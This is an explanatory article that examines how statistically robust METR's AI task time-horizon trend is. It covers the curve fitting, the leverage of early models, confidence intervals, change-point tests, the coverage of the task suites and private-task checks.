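# How statistically robust is the trend in AI task horizons?

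## How a time horizon and its trend are calculated

A time horizon measures what an AI model can do in units of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an announcement accompanying a paper of the same name by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). They wanted a scale that could measure both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, and they cover too narrow a range of difficulty to compare such different models.

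When METR plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates, the growth looked exponential, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The chart became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to set off the campaign for a slowdown in AI development (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). How firmly the data support the trend depends on how METR calculates it. METR first works out a horizon for each model, then fits a line through the horizons.

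### From test results to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which are single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. They added these because models from before 2023 failed everything longer than a minute and would otherwise have had no measurable horizon. One of the shortest tasks is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. This first suite is called TH1. METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks in January 2026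 as TH1.1. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced TH2.

METR then timed people doing the tasks. For HCAST and RE-Bench, it hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, had them work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and paid bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the very short tasks. In total, people made more than 800 attempts and worked for 2,529 hours. A task's human completion time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is calculated by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a time. For example, successful attempts of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, while their ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times tend to differ by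 multiples and because it predicted the AI results better.

Some tasks have no time of this kind. Researchers had to estimate one for 21 HCAST tasks. Everyone who attempted the RE-Bench tasks had the same eight hours, so METR assigned those tasks a time of eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times (METR now makes six attempts) through a scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands on a computer. A program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. GPT-2, the oldest model, could not run in the scaffold, so METR entered zeros for it on all the longer tasks. METR thought this was safe because the much stronger GPT-3 had scored zero on the same tasks.

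From these marks METR fits a success curve for each model. It assumes that the probability p of success on a task depends on the task's human completion time t in this way:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape and equals one half at x = 0. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The other unknown, β, is the steepness, and a larger β makes success fall faster as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter, so going from ten minutes to twenty lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

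Take a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 89% of ten-minute tasks, 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. To find its 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Success is then four times as likely as failure, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

For the example this is 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or 120 × 0.20, which is about 24 minutes. The value 0.86 is a realistic one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to that steepness. Models differ, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had horizons of 59 and about 15 minutes, a ratio of four, which puts its β close to 1. (Nguyen and Fithian write the curve with base-2 logarithms, so that a steepness of 0.86 appears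 in their notation as 0.60.)

METR fits h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. These two values determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. One of the paper's lead authors pointed out in a later METR note on its limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on very hard tasks, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

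Many of the tasks used in the fit belong to families, such as a group of tasks that ask for crossword puzzles of different sizes. A model that succeeds at one task in a family tends to succeed at the others, so sixteen crossword tasks carry much less information than sixteen unrelated ones. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of sixteen has a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4, compared with 1 for a task that has no family. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would give the crossword family sixteen times the influence of the single task, and weighting all families equally, which would give them the same influence. The choice is somewhat arbitrary but has little effect on the horizons, which changed by less than 10% when the weights were dropped in a 2026 METR research note on modelling assumptions.

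The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. Exam designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers, but METR fixes a task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. The horizon is therefore measured in minutes, and one model's horizon does not depend on which other models METR tested. Human time is a good but imperfect proxy for how difficult a task is for an AI. In the original data, it accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. Other curves could replace the logistic one, and some fit better.

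The first stage does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means that the stage does not build exponential growth into the horizons.

### What a horizon is not

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements.

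A horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an AI can do. The tasks come mostly from software work, have clear success criteria, and can be graded by a program. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what someone new to the problem, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could do in two hours. An experienced employee can be much faster. On a handful of real issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an employee's work. According to the lead author's note, some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, and doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may need more help each time.

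Succeeding "half the time" at a given task length could also mean passing every task on half its attempts, or always passing half of the tasks and never the rest. In practice, results fall between these extremes. For example, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

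### From horizons to a doubling time

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against the date the developer announced the model, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time in years is one divided by the slope. For example, a slope of 1.72 means the horizon doubles every 212 days, or grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

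Kwa and colleagues first estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Their revised estimate is 207 days. Both round to the headline figure of seven months. An exponential trend fitted about a dozen points closely, with an R² of at least 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), while linear and hyperbolic growth both fitted badly. Fitting the trend to other periods gives different doubling times, and in its announcement METR was fairly confident only in a range of one to four doublings a year.

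The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, but this is weaker confirmation of the 50% trend than it seems. If β is about the same for every model, each model's 80% horizon is about the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two trends must have similar doubling times.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times. METR draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and refits the success curves and the trend line. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 10,000 doubling times, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. Results within a family tend to be similar, as do repeated attempts at one task, so a bootstrap that treated every attempt as separate evidence would produce an interval far too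 narrow.

For a single model, the same procedure gives very wide ranges. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Intervals have typically extended a factor of two in each direction. The doubling time is much less uncertain, partly because the horizons on the chart differ by factors of hundreds and thousands, so errors of a factor of two have little effect on the trend. The errors are also largely shared between models. Tasks of equal length vary a lot in how hard AI models find them, so a sample that happens to contain many of the easier ones raises every model's horizon, which shifts the whole trend line upwards but hardly changes its slope.

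The interval of 171 to 249 days covers only the uncertainty from sampling tasks and attempts. METR treats the human completion times as exact, and every round uses the same models, release dates and logistic curve. The interval therefore indicates how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks of the same kind, and the total uncertainty is larger.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

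If METR had hired slow workers, and every human completion time in the suite were too long by the same factor c, the doubling time would still be correct. The formula for the success curve depends on h and t only through log h − log t, so the fit would make every horizon too long by a factor of c and leave β unchanged. Every point on the chart would be too high by log c, and so would the trend line, but its slope would be the same.

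An error that varies with task length, however, changes the slope of the trend line. If the error is small for short tasks and large for long ones, it is also small for weak models and large for strong ones, because a model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability. Strong models are usually more recent, so the error grows with release date. An error that depends directly on release date also changes the slope. The table shows the effect of correcting different errors for three hypothetical models released 14 months apart, with measured horizons of 10, 40 and 160 minutes.

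| Mistake in the measurement | First model | Second model | Third model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 min | 40 min | 160 min | 7.0 months |
| All human times twice too long | 5 min | 20 min | 80 min | 7.0 months |
| Human times correct at 10 minutes, twice too long at 160 | 10 min | 28 min | 80 min | 9.3 months |
| Poor scaffold halved the first model's horizon | 20 min | 40 min | 160 min | 9.3 months |

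An error in the doubling time changes a forecast far more than an error in the horizons does. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, they would reach one working month (167 hours) after eight doublings, or 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that would take one more doubling, about 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would change the date by only about two years.

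Some evidence suggests that real timing errors can be mostly of the kind that has little effect on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between human workers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tested.

The tilting kind does occur, however. METR found a clear case when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. Annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. Getting to know the code takes a while even for a small fix, so leaving that time out shortens the easy tasks most, proportionally. METR's own workers averaged about 33 minutes on four fixes from the "under 15 minutes" category, compared with about four minutes based on the annotators'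 ranges. On two fixes from the one-to-four-hour category, the workers averaged 132 minutes, close to the annotators' 120. The benchmark therefore understated the horizons of weak models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with 6.4 on METR's tasks, while o1's was slightly higher than on METR's tasks. This made the fitted trend too steep, with a doubling time of under three months. Samples of four and two fixes are tiny, but the error is in the direction one would expect from how the annotators defined the times.

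A tilting error, one that changes with task length, distorts the trend more when the models cover a shorter stretch of the scale. If the recorded time is c × (true time)^k, the fitted horizons follow the same rule, and the trend slope is k times too large, whatever the value of c. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Suppose the recorded times for the longest tasks are too long by a factor of two relative to those for the shortest, with the error growing evenly in between. One of the 13 doublings is then spurious, and a measured doubling time of 212 days should be about 229. The lead author's note uses this reasoning to argue that timing errors linked to task length cannot change the long-run trend much. The argument is weaker over a shorter period. If the models span only three doublings and one is spurious, the true doubling time is 1.5 times the measured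 one.

A single model can introduce an error linked to release date, as in the last row of the table. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on the scaffolds for each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. The effect of such an error on the trend depends heavily on the model's release date. With three evenly spaced dates, the least-squares slope depends only on the first and last points, so the middle horizon could be wrong by any factor without changing the doubling time.

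## Refits that change the models or the dates

The long-run trend rests on very few AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of the original paper, fits the trend to 12 frontier models released between February 2019 and April 2025. Three of these came out before 2023, two in 2023, and seven in 2024 or 2025. By January 2026, METR had measured 33 models on TH1 and counted 17 as frontier models. It had measured 14 models on TH1.1 and counted 11 as frontier models.

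Each of the twelve models in the original fit held the record for the longest horizon when it came out, some by a small margin. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the best earlier model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warned that it matters little whether a model is just below the previous record or 20% above it, because the measurement errors are larger than that. The fit still includes GPT-4o and leaves out Claude 3 Opus, which had a horizon of 6.4 minutes.

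### The weight of GPT-2 and GPT-3

A least-squares line does not give each of its points the same influence. A model whose release date is far from the others can pull the line more strongly, and statisticians call this its leverage:

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(x − x̄)²

Here n is the number of models, x is the model's release date, x̄ is the average date, and the sum runs over all the models. If a model's log horizon changes, the fitted line at its release date moves by a fraction of that change, and this fraction is the model's leverage. The leverages add up to two because a straight line has two unknowns, so the average among twelve models is 0.17.

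| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 sec | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 sec | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 sec | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.6 min | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 min | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 min | 0.10 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 min | 0.11 |
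| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 min | 0.12 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 0.14 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 min | 0.15 |

The first term of the formula is the same for every model and concerns the height of the line. The second term is the model's share of the spread in dates, which matters for the slope. GPT-2's share is 45% and GPT-3's is 23%, so two obsolete models supply about two thirds of the information on how fast horizons grow.

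The earliest models influence the trend most, and their horizons could be badly wrong because METR measured them on single-step tasks lasting a few seconds. METR argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. The release dates allow a check, since changing one model's log horizon by δ changes the slope by δ(x − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)², where x is a model's release date and x̄ is the mean date. With GPT-2 at half a second, the doubling time would be about 186 days instead of 207, and with GPT-2 at three seconds it would be about 214. A sixfold error in the most influential point thus changes the doubling time by 28 days, less than half the width of METR's confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The same error in the horizon of the first GPT-4 would change the slope by about 1%.

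The original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest substitutes, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitute for GPT-3 were twice as capable as the original, the true trend would be about 4% steeper.

Refitting the line without one model at a time changes the doubling time by at most nine days. All twelve horizons in the table give a doubling time of 204 days, close to the published 207. The estimate falls to 195 days without GPT-2 and rises to 209 without o3, and leaving out any other model has a smaller effect. Removing both GPT-2 and GPT-3 lowers it to about 171 days. Single removals understate how much the trend depends on these two models, because either one can hold the early end of the line in place when the other is missing.

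Kwa and colleagues also ran a bootstrap that resampled the models, as one part of a sensitivity analysis of when AI would reach a horizon of one working month. With their sources of noise combined, they found little probability that horizons were doubling much more slowly than once every eight months. This kind of bootstrap is crude with twelve models, because about one resample in nine contains neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3, and the fitted line then depends on models from 2022 onwards.

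### Doubling times for different starting dates

Dropping the early models altogether shortens the doubling time, and the later the starting date, the shorter it gets. METR published these estimates in January 2026, in days, with 95% confidence intervals where it gave them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using TH1 horizons before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
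| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because both fits use the same values for their most influential points. METR reused the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on TH1.1, which would have required major changes to the scaffold. Among the models it did rerun, the new mix of tasks lowered the horizons of the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The two GPT-4 models are near the middle of the full date range, so lowering their horizons barely changes the slope of the line, which depends heavily on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at the early end. It does make the points curve more, and METR noted that the straight line fitted slightly less well than before. In the fit since 2023, the same two models are the earliest points, so lowering their horizons makes the line much steeper.

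METR later found a mistake in its curve fitting that affects the TH1.1 figures. Correcting it in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR (2026). If the newest model's horizon fell by the full 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, the doubling time since 2024 would rise from 89 days to about 93, and the doubling time since 2023 would rise from 131 days to about 137.

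In a similar comparison in the original paper, models from 2023 to 2025, measured without the very short tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days, against 207 for the whole period. Kwa and colleagues judged the difference to be within the margin of error and took the result mainly as reassurance that the recent data agreed with the longer trend. They had written the short tasks because of an early version of this fit, which had only two models from 2023 and very wide error bars. Restricting that fit to 2024 changed the doubling time from six months to three.

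Short windows give noisy slopes, mainly because of how line fitting works. The standard error of a fitted slope is s/√(Σ(x − x̄)²), where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line and x is each model's release date. If models come out at even intervals, halving the window halves the number of models and brings their dates closer together. The sum under the root falls to about one eighth, so the standard error grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

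Real releases cluster in time, which makes a slope fitted to a short period even less certain. The seven frontier models of 2024 and 2025 in the original fit appeared within eleven months. They are more than half of the models, but for the same scatter, the slope fitted to them has a standard error eight times that of the slope for the whole period. If the scatter is 0.6 doublings, as it is around the long-run line, the standard errors are 0.09 doublings a year for the full fit and 0.7 for the seven models. The long-run trend is about 1.8 doublings a year.

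The doubling time then depends most on the models at the two ends of the window, GPT-4o and o3. Fitting all seven horizons gives a doubling time of about 107 days. Leaving out either model lengthens it to about 117 days, and leaving out both lengthens it to 140. GPT-4o, which was included because its horizon was half a minute longer than the previous best, has a leverage of 0.44 in this fit.

Published estimates of the doubling time for 2024 alone show how unstable such fits are. Kwa and colleagues report about three months when they use only the longer tasks and 143 days when they include the short ones. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025, compared with 210 days historically. All of these figures come from METR's data for a handful of models.

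The choice of dates matters as well. Greenblatt counted o3 as a 2025 model because OpenAI released it in April of that year. OpenAI had already shown it in December 2024, and using that date would move one of the largest jumps in the series into 2024 and shorten the doubling time for the seven recent models from 107 days to about 99. Such choices have less effect over the whole period. Kwa and colleagues tried replacing release dates with estimated training dates and list this among the changes to which their results were largely robust. The doubling time would change only if the delay between training and release grew or shrank over the years, because a constant delay would move the trend line sideways without changing its slope.

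### Whether growth sped up in 2024

Many readers took the shorter doubling times as proof that progress had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after TH1.1 was released, argued that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It put the doubling time at four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. It also acknowledged that the case for a speed-up in METR's original report had rested on six data points.

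A shorter doubling time in a later window is not enough to show a bend in the trend, because any scattered set of points has stretches that are steeper than the whole. A trend line with a bend has to fit the data better than one straight line by more than chance would explain, with enough models on both sides of the bend. The data also have to distinguish a bend from a single jump, after which growth returns to its old rate.

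Kwa and colleagues did not run a change-point analysis, which tests whether and where a trend changes slope, but they recommended one if fast growth continued. Their closest result is that o3 lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a deviation at least this large would have a 0.6% chance of occurring if the trend were unchanged. That would be striking if o3 had been chosen in advance, but it attracted attention because it was high. Any of twelve models might have stood out, so a cautious correction multiplies the p-value by twelve, to 0.07. A single high point is also as consistent with a jump as with a change in slope.

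A simple test is possible with the twelve horizons in the table above. It replaces the single line with two straight pieces that meet at a chosen date, then compares the squared errors that remain, measured in doublings. One line leaves a total of 3.41. Two pieces that meet at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 leave 1.72, with doubling times of about 224 days before and 117 days after. The second piece uses up one more unknown, leaving nine degrees of freedom, so the test statistic is

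F = (3.41 − 1.72)/(1.72/9) ≈ 8.9

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015. If the pieces meet at the start of 2024 instead, the p-value is 0.06. If they meet at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, it is 0.17.

The apparent strength of the evidence depends on where one puts the bend, and nobody proposed May 2024 before seeing the data. If the underlying trend were straight and the tests at ten candidate dates were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates overlap, so the real false-positive rate is lower, but a p-value of 0.015 for the best of several dates is still much weaker evidence than it looks. The p-value calculation also treats the twelve models' errors as independent, although several of the models are closely related and come from the same developer. On the data available in spring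 2025, a speed-up was plausible but unproven.

Later models provide a fairer test of whether the trend has sped up, because METR had raised that possibility before they came out. On TH1.1, METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. With a doubling time of 207 days, Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, would have reached about 150 minutes. METR measured it at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, which implies a doubling about every 113 days. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR found that its horizon fell to seven hours and 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, but even that figure implies a doubling roughly every four months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

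Greenblatt suggested in August that a one-time jump at o3 could explain the fast growth of 2025, with progress since then closer to the historical average. This was reasonable at the time, since going from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of about 204 days on TH1. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar pattern in the 80% horizons, which appeared to stagnate after GPT-4, climb quickly until o3 and then return to the earlier slope. The 50% horizons fit this explanation less well once Opus 4.5 is included. From o3 to Opus 4.5, they doubled every 137 days on TH1 and every 158 days on TH1.1. Both rates are slower than the fits since 2024 but clearly faster than the long-run trend, so a jump may explain part of the speed-up but probably not all of it.

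The trend in horizons could really have bent without any change in the pace of AI development. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes. By their estimate, going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. On TH1.1, the GPT-4 models of 2023 had horizons of about three and a half minutes, and by February 2025 the record was an hour. Horizons therefore passed through the easier range in 2024, when steady improvement in ability would have looked like a speed-up. The growth from one hour to more than five during 2025 is above that range, so this explanation fits 2024 better than 2025.

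For 2025, the main worry is the accuracy of human completion times for long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates. A systematic error in those estimates would change the trend's slope, and METR acknowledges that it could misjudge the acceleration in 2025 as a result.

The evidence for faster growth since 2024 on METR's tasks is good, mainly because models released after METR first raised the idea have supported it. The new rate is much less certain. The doubling time since 2024 comes out anywhere between three and five months, depending on the task suite, the starting date and the first and last models included. The data also do not show that growth sped up at one particular moment. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four trend shapes fit the existing TH1.1 horizons about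 equally well.

TH1.1 can add little on what has happened since. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. There is other evidence for a second speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a METR report on Anthropic concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to three times. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so it cannot be read as a doubling time for horizons. A break date in October 2025 also needs the same scrutiny as one in 2024.

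### How the choice of models affects the slope

METR said in 2026 that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes models whose autonomy it is assessing for risk. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon. For TH1.1, METR also skipped older models that had been far from the frontier.

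*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR adds new models only when it expects them to advance the frontier, and that a steady exponential then follows almost automatically from the method. The first point is largely fair, but the second is overstated. Plotting only record-holders guarantees that the points rise, but not that they rise by a similar factor each year, since the release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. If the record rose by only a tenth in a year, the chart would show a nearly flat stretch.

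Skipping a frontier model that lies close to the trend makes the estimated trend less precise but doesn't bias it. The slope would be biased only if METR tended to skip models that were unusually strong or weak for their date, and did so more at one end of the period than the other.

Models chosen because they set records have measured horizons that are too long on average. Every measurement contains some luck, and a model is more likely to set a record when its luck is good. A lucky record is also harder to beat, so the next model needs either a real advance or some luck of its own to appear on the trend line.

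If three equally capable models are released at about the same time, and the independent part of the error in each horizon estimate has a standard deviation of half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), the highest estimate will be too high by 0.42 doublings on average. This makes the recorded frontier horizon about a third too long. The average excess would be 0.28 doublings with two models and zero with one. Errors that all models share, such as those from an unusually easy set of tasks, do not add to this excess because they do not affect which model ranks first.

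This overestimate has probably grown over time, which makes the trend too steep. METR measured three models from before 2023 and 30 since, so the early records had hardly any competitors and the recent ones had many. If the competition had been equally close throughout, the overestimate would raise the whole line without changing the doubling time.

The effect on the long-run trend is small. The horizon doubled nearly twelve times between GPT-2 and o3. If luck at the recent end accounts for 0.42 of those doublings, the doubling time should be about 215 days instead of 207. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled fewer than six times on TH1, and the same amount of luck would mean a true doubling time of about 178 days instead of 165.

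## Refits that change the tasks

A horizon depends on which tasks METR happens to have. In its 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR called the mix of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of every choice in the statistical analysis. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 tasks. These have to cover human work lasting from one second to 30 hours, and they vary in subject and in how clearly they are specified. If most of the three-hour tasks in a suite are cybersecurity puzzles, a model's results at that length mainly measure how good it is at cybersecurity.

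### How thinly the tasks cover the scale

Without the 66 single-step tasks, TH1.1 has 162 tasks between about one minute and 30 hours. That range spans nearly 11 doublings, so there are about 15 tasks per doubling. TH1 had 104 tasks in the same range, or just under ten per doubling.

Running a model six times on a task gives METR little more information than running it once, because a model usually either can do the task or can't. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about 60% of model-task pairs would show all passes or all failures if repeated attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates the fitted curves predict. The actual figure is 83%.

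This makes it possible to estimate how precisely a suite can measure a horizon. Suppose that each task counts as a single pass or failure, that the tasks are independent, and that their lengths are spread evenly on a log scale. The standard error of the natural logarithm of a model's horizon is then about

1/√(βρ)

where β is the steepness and ρ is the number of tasks per doubling divided by 0.69. With a steepness of 0.86, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.8 in each direction on TH1 and 1.6 on TH1.1. METR's own intervals are close to this. For o3, METR estimated 94 minutes on TH1, with an interval of 48 to 165, and 121 minutes on TH1.1, with an interval of 74 to 201. Because of the square root, METR would need four times as many tasks to make the interval half as wide on the log scale.

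### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025 the frontier horizon moved through the one-to-four-hour range. *How to game the METR plot* noted that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range, and argued that nobody should draw conclusions about AI timelines or the ranking of individual models from so few.

Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling. If a model passed every task up to its horizon and failed all the longer ones, one more pass would lengthen its horizon by about 10%, which is a month of progress at the long-run rate of growth. Real success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, but the overall scores show that the estimate is about right. A commenter on the post put o3's score on the whole suite at 66% and Claude Opus 4.5's at 75%, and the horizon of Opus 4.5 was three times as long. That is a gain of about 15 of the 170 tasks over 1.6 doublings, or about nine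 tasks per doubling.

The post's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its measured horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task that takes people two to four hours. That range had six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. According to the post, Anthropic may have held back on training this skill because it is dangerous. If so, one company's policy on one subject noticeably shortened the measured horizon of the best model of early 2025.

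The post also says that labs could raise their horizons deliberately. The paper describing HCAST lists the subject of each task, and most tasks between 90 minutes and three and a half hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A lab could buy or generate training data on those subjects without seeing the tasks. The post does not claim that any lab has done this to improve its place on the chart, since labs have commercial reasons to train these skills anyway. If labs had always concentrated equally on these subjects, all the horizons would be too long by a similar factor and the doubling time would be unaffected. If they have concentrated on them more each year, the measured trend is steeper than it would be for software work in general.

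One commenter pointed out that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, which changes by only about five days when o3 is left out. Another commenter replied that the AI industry has changed so much that the six-year trend is little help in predicting the future, and that forecasters need a good measure of recent growth, which the 14 tasks cannot provide.

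The second commenter is right about short periods. On TH1 the horizon doubled 2.4 times in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, or once every 115 days. With seven tasks per doubling, the formula above gives a single model's horizon an interval of a factor of 1.9 in each direction. If only Opus 4.5's horizon were wrong by up to that much, the doubling time could be anything from 83 to 189 days. METR's published intervals already reflect this uncertainty, but many readers of the chart looked only at the points.

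A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, explained that the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and newer models' scores on them rise by a roughly constant amount each year. METR chose the even spread but observed the steady rise in scores.

### What happens when tasks are left out

The relationship between human time and AI success remains without the 66 single-step tasks, which stretch the scale far below one minute. When a commenter on the same post removed them, average success fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling in task length, compared with 7.2 with them included. Human time explained much less of the variation, however, with an R² of 0.51 instead of 0.83. One of the original paper's authors replied that this is expected when the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the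 differences between them, however well it predicted difficulty over a wider range. In METR's modelling note, leaving out the single-step tasks changed horizons by less than 10%.

Kwa and colleagues split the longer tasks by how messy they are. They scored each task on 16 features of real work that benchmarks tend to lack, such as an environment that changes during the task, mistakes that cannot be undone, or no clear way to check the result. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The test covers only a limited range of messiness, because none of the tasks had more than half of the 16 features, and much professional work would have more.

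#### Private tasks only

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, along with their solutions. These are one of the 66 single-step tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. METR asks developers not to train on them. If models had learned the answers, their horizons should be shorter on the private tasks alone. When METR tested this, most 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down. The 80% horizons changed more, and fell for most of the recent models.

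Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to seven hours and 11 minutes. METR compared its results with those of Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not always pass:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
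| RE-Bench: predict a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repair a model's damaged embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: research question on which option does worse | 0% | 0% |

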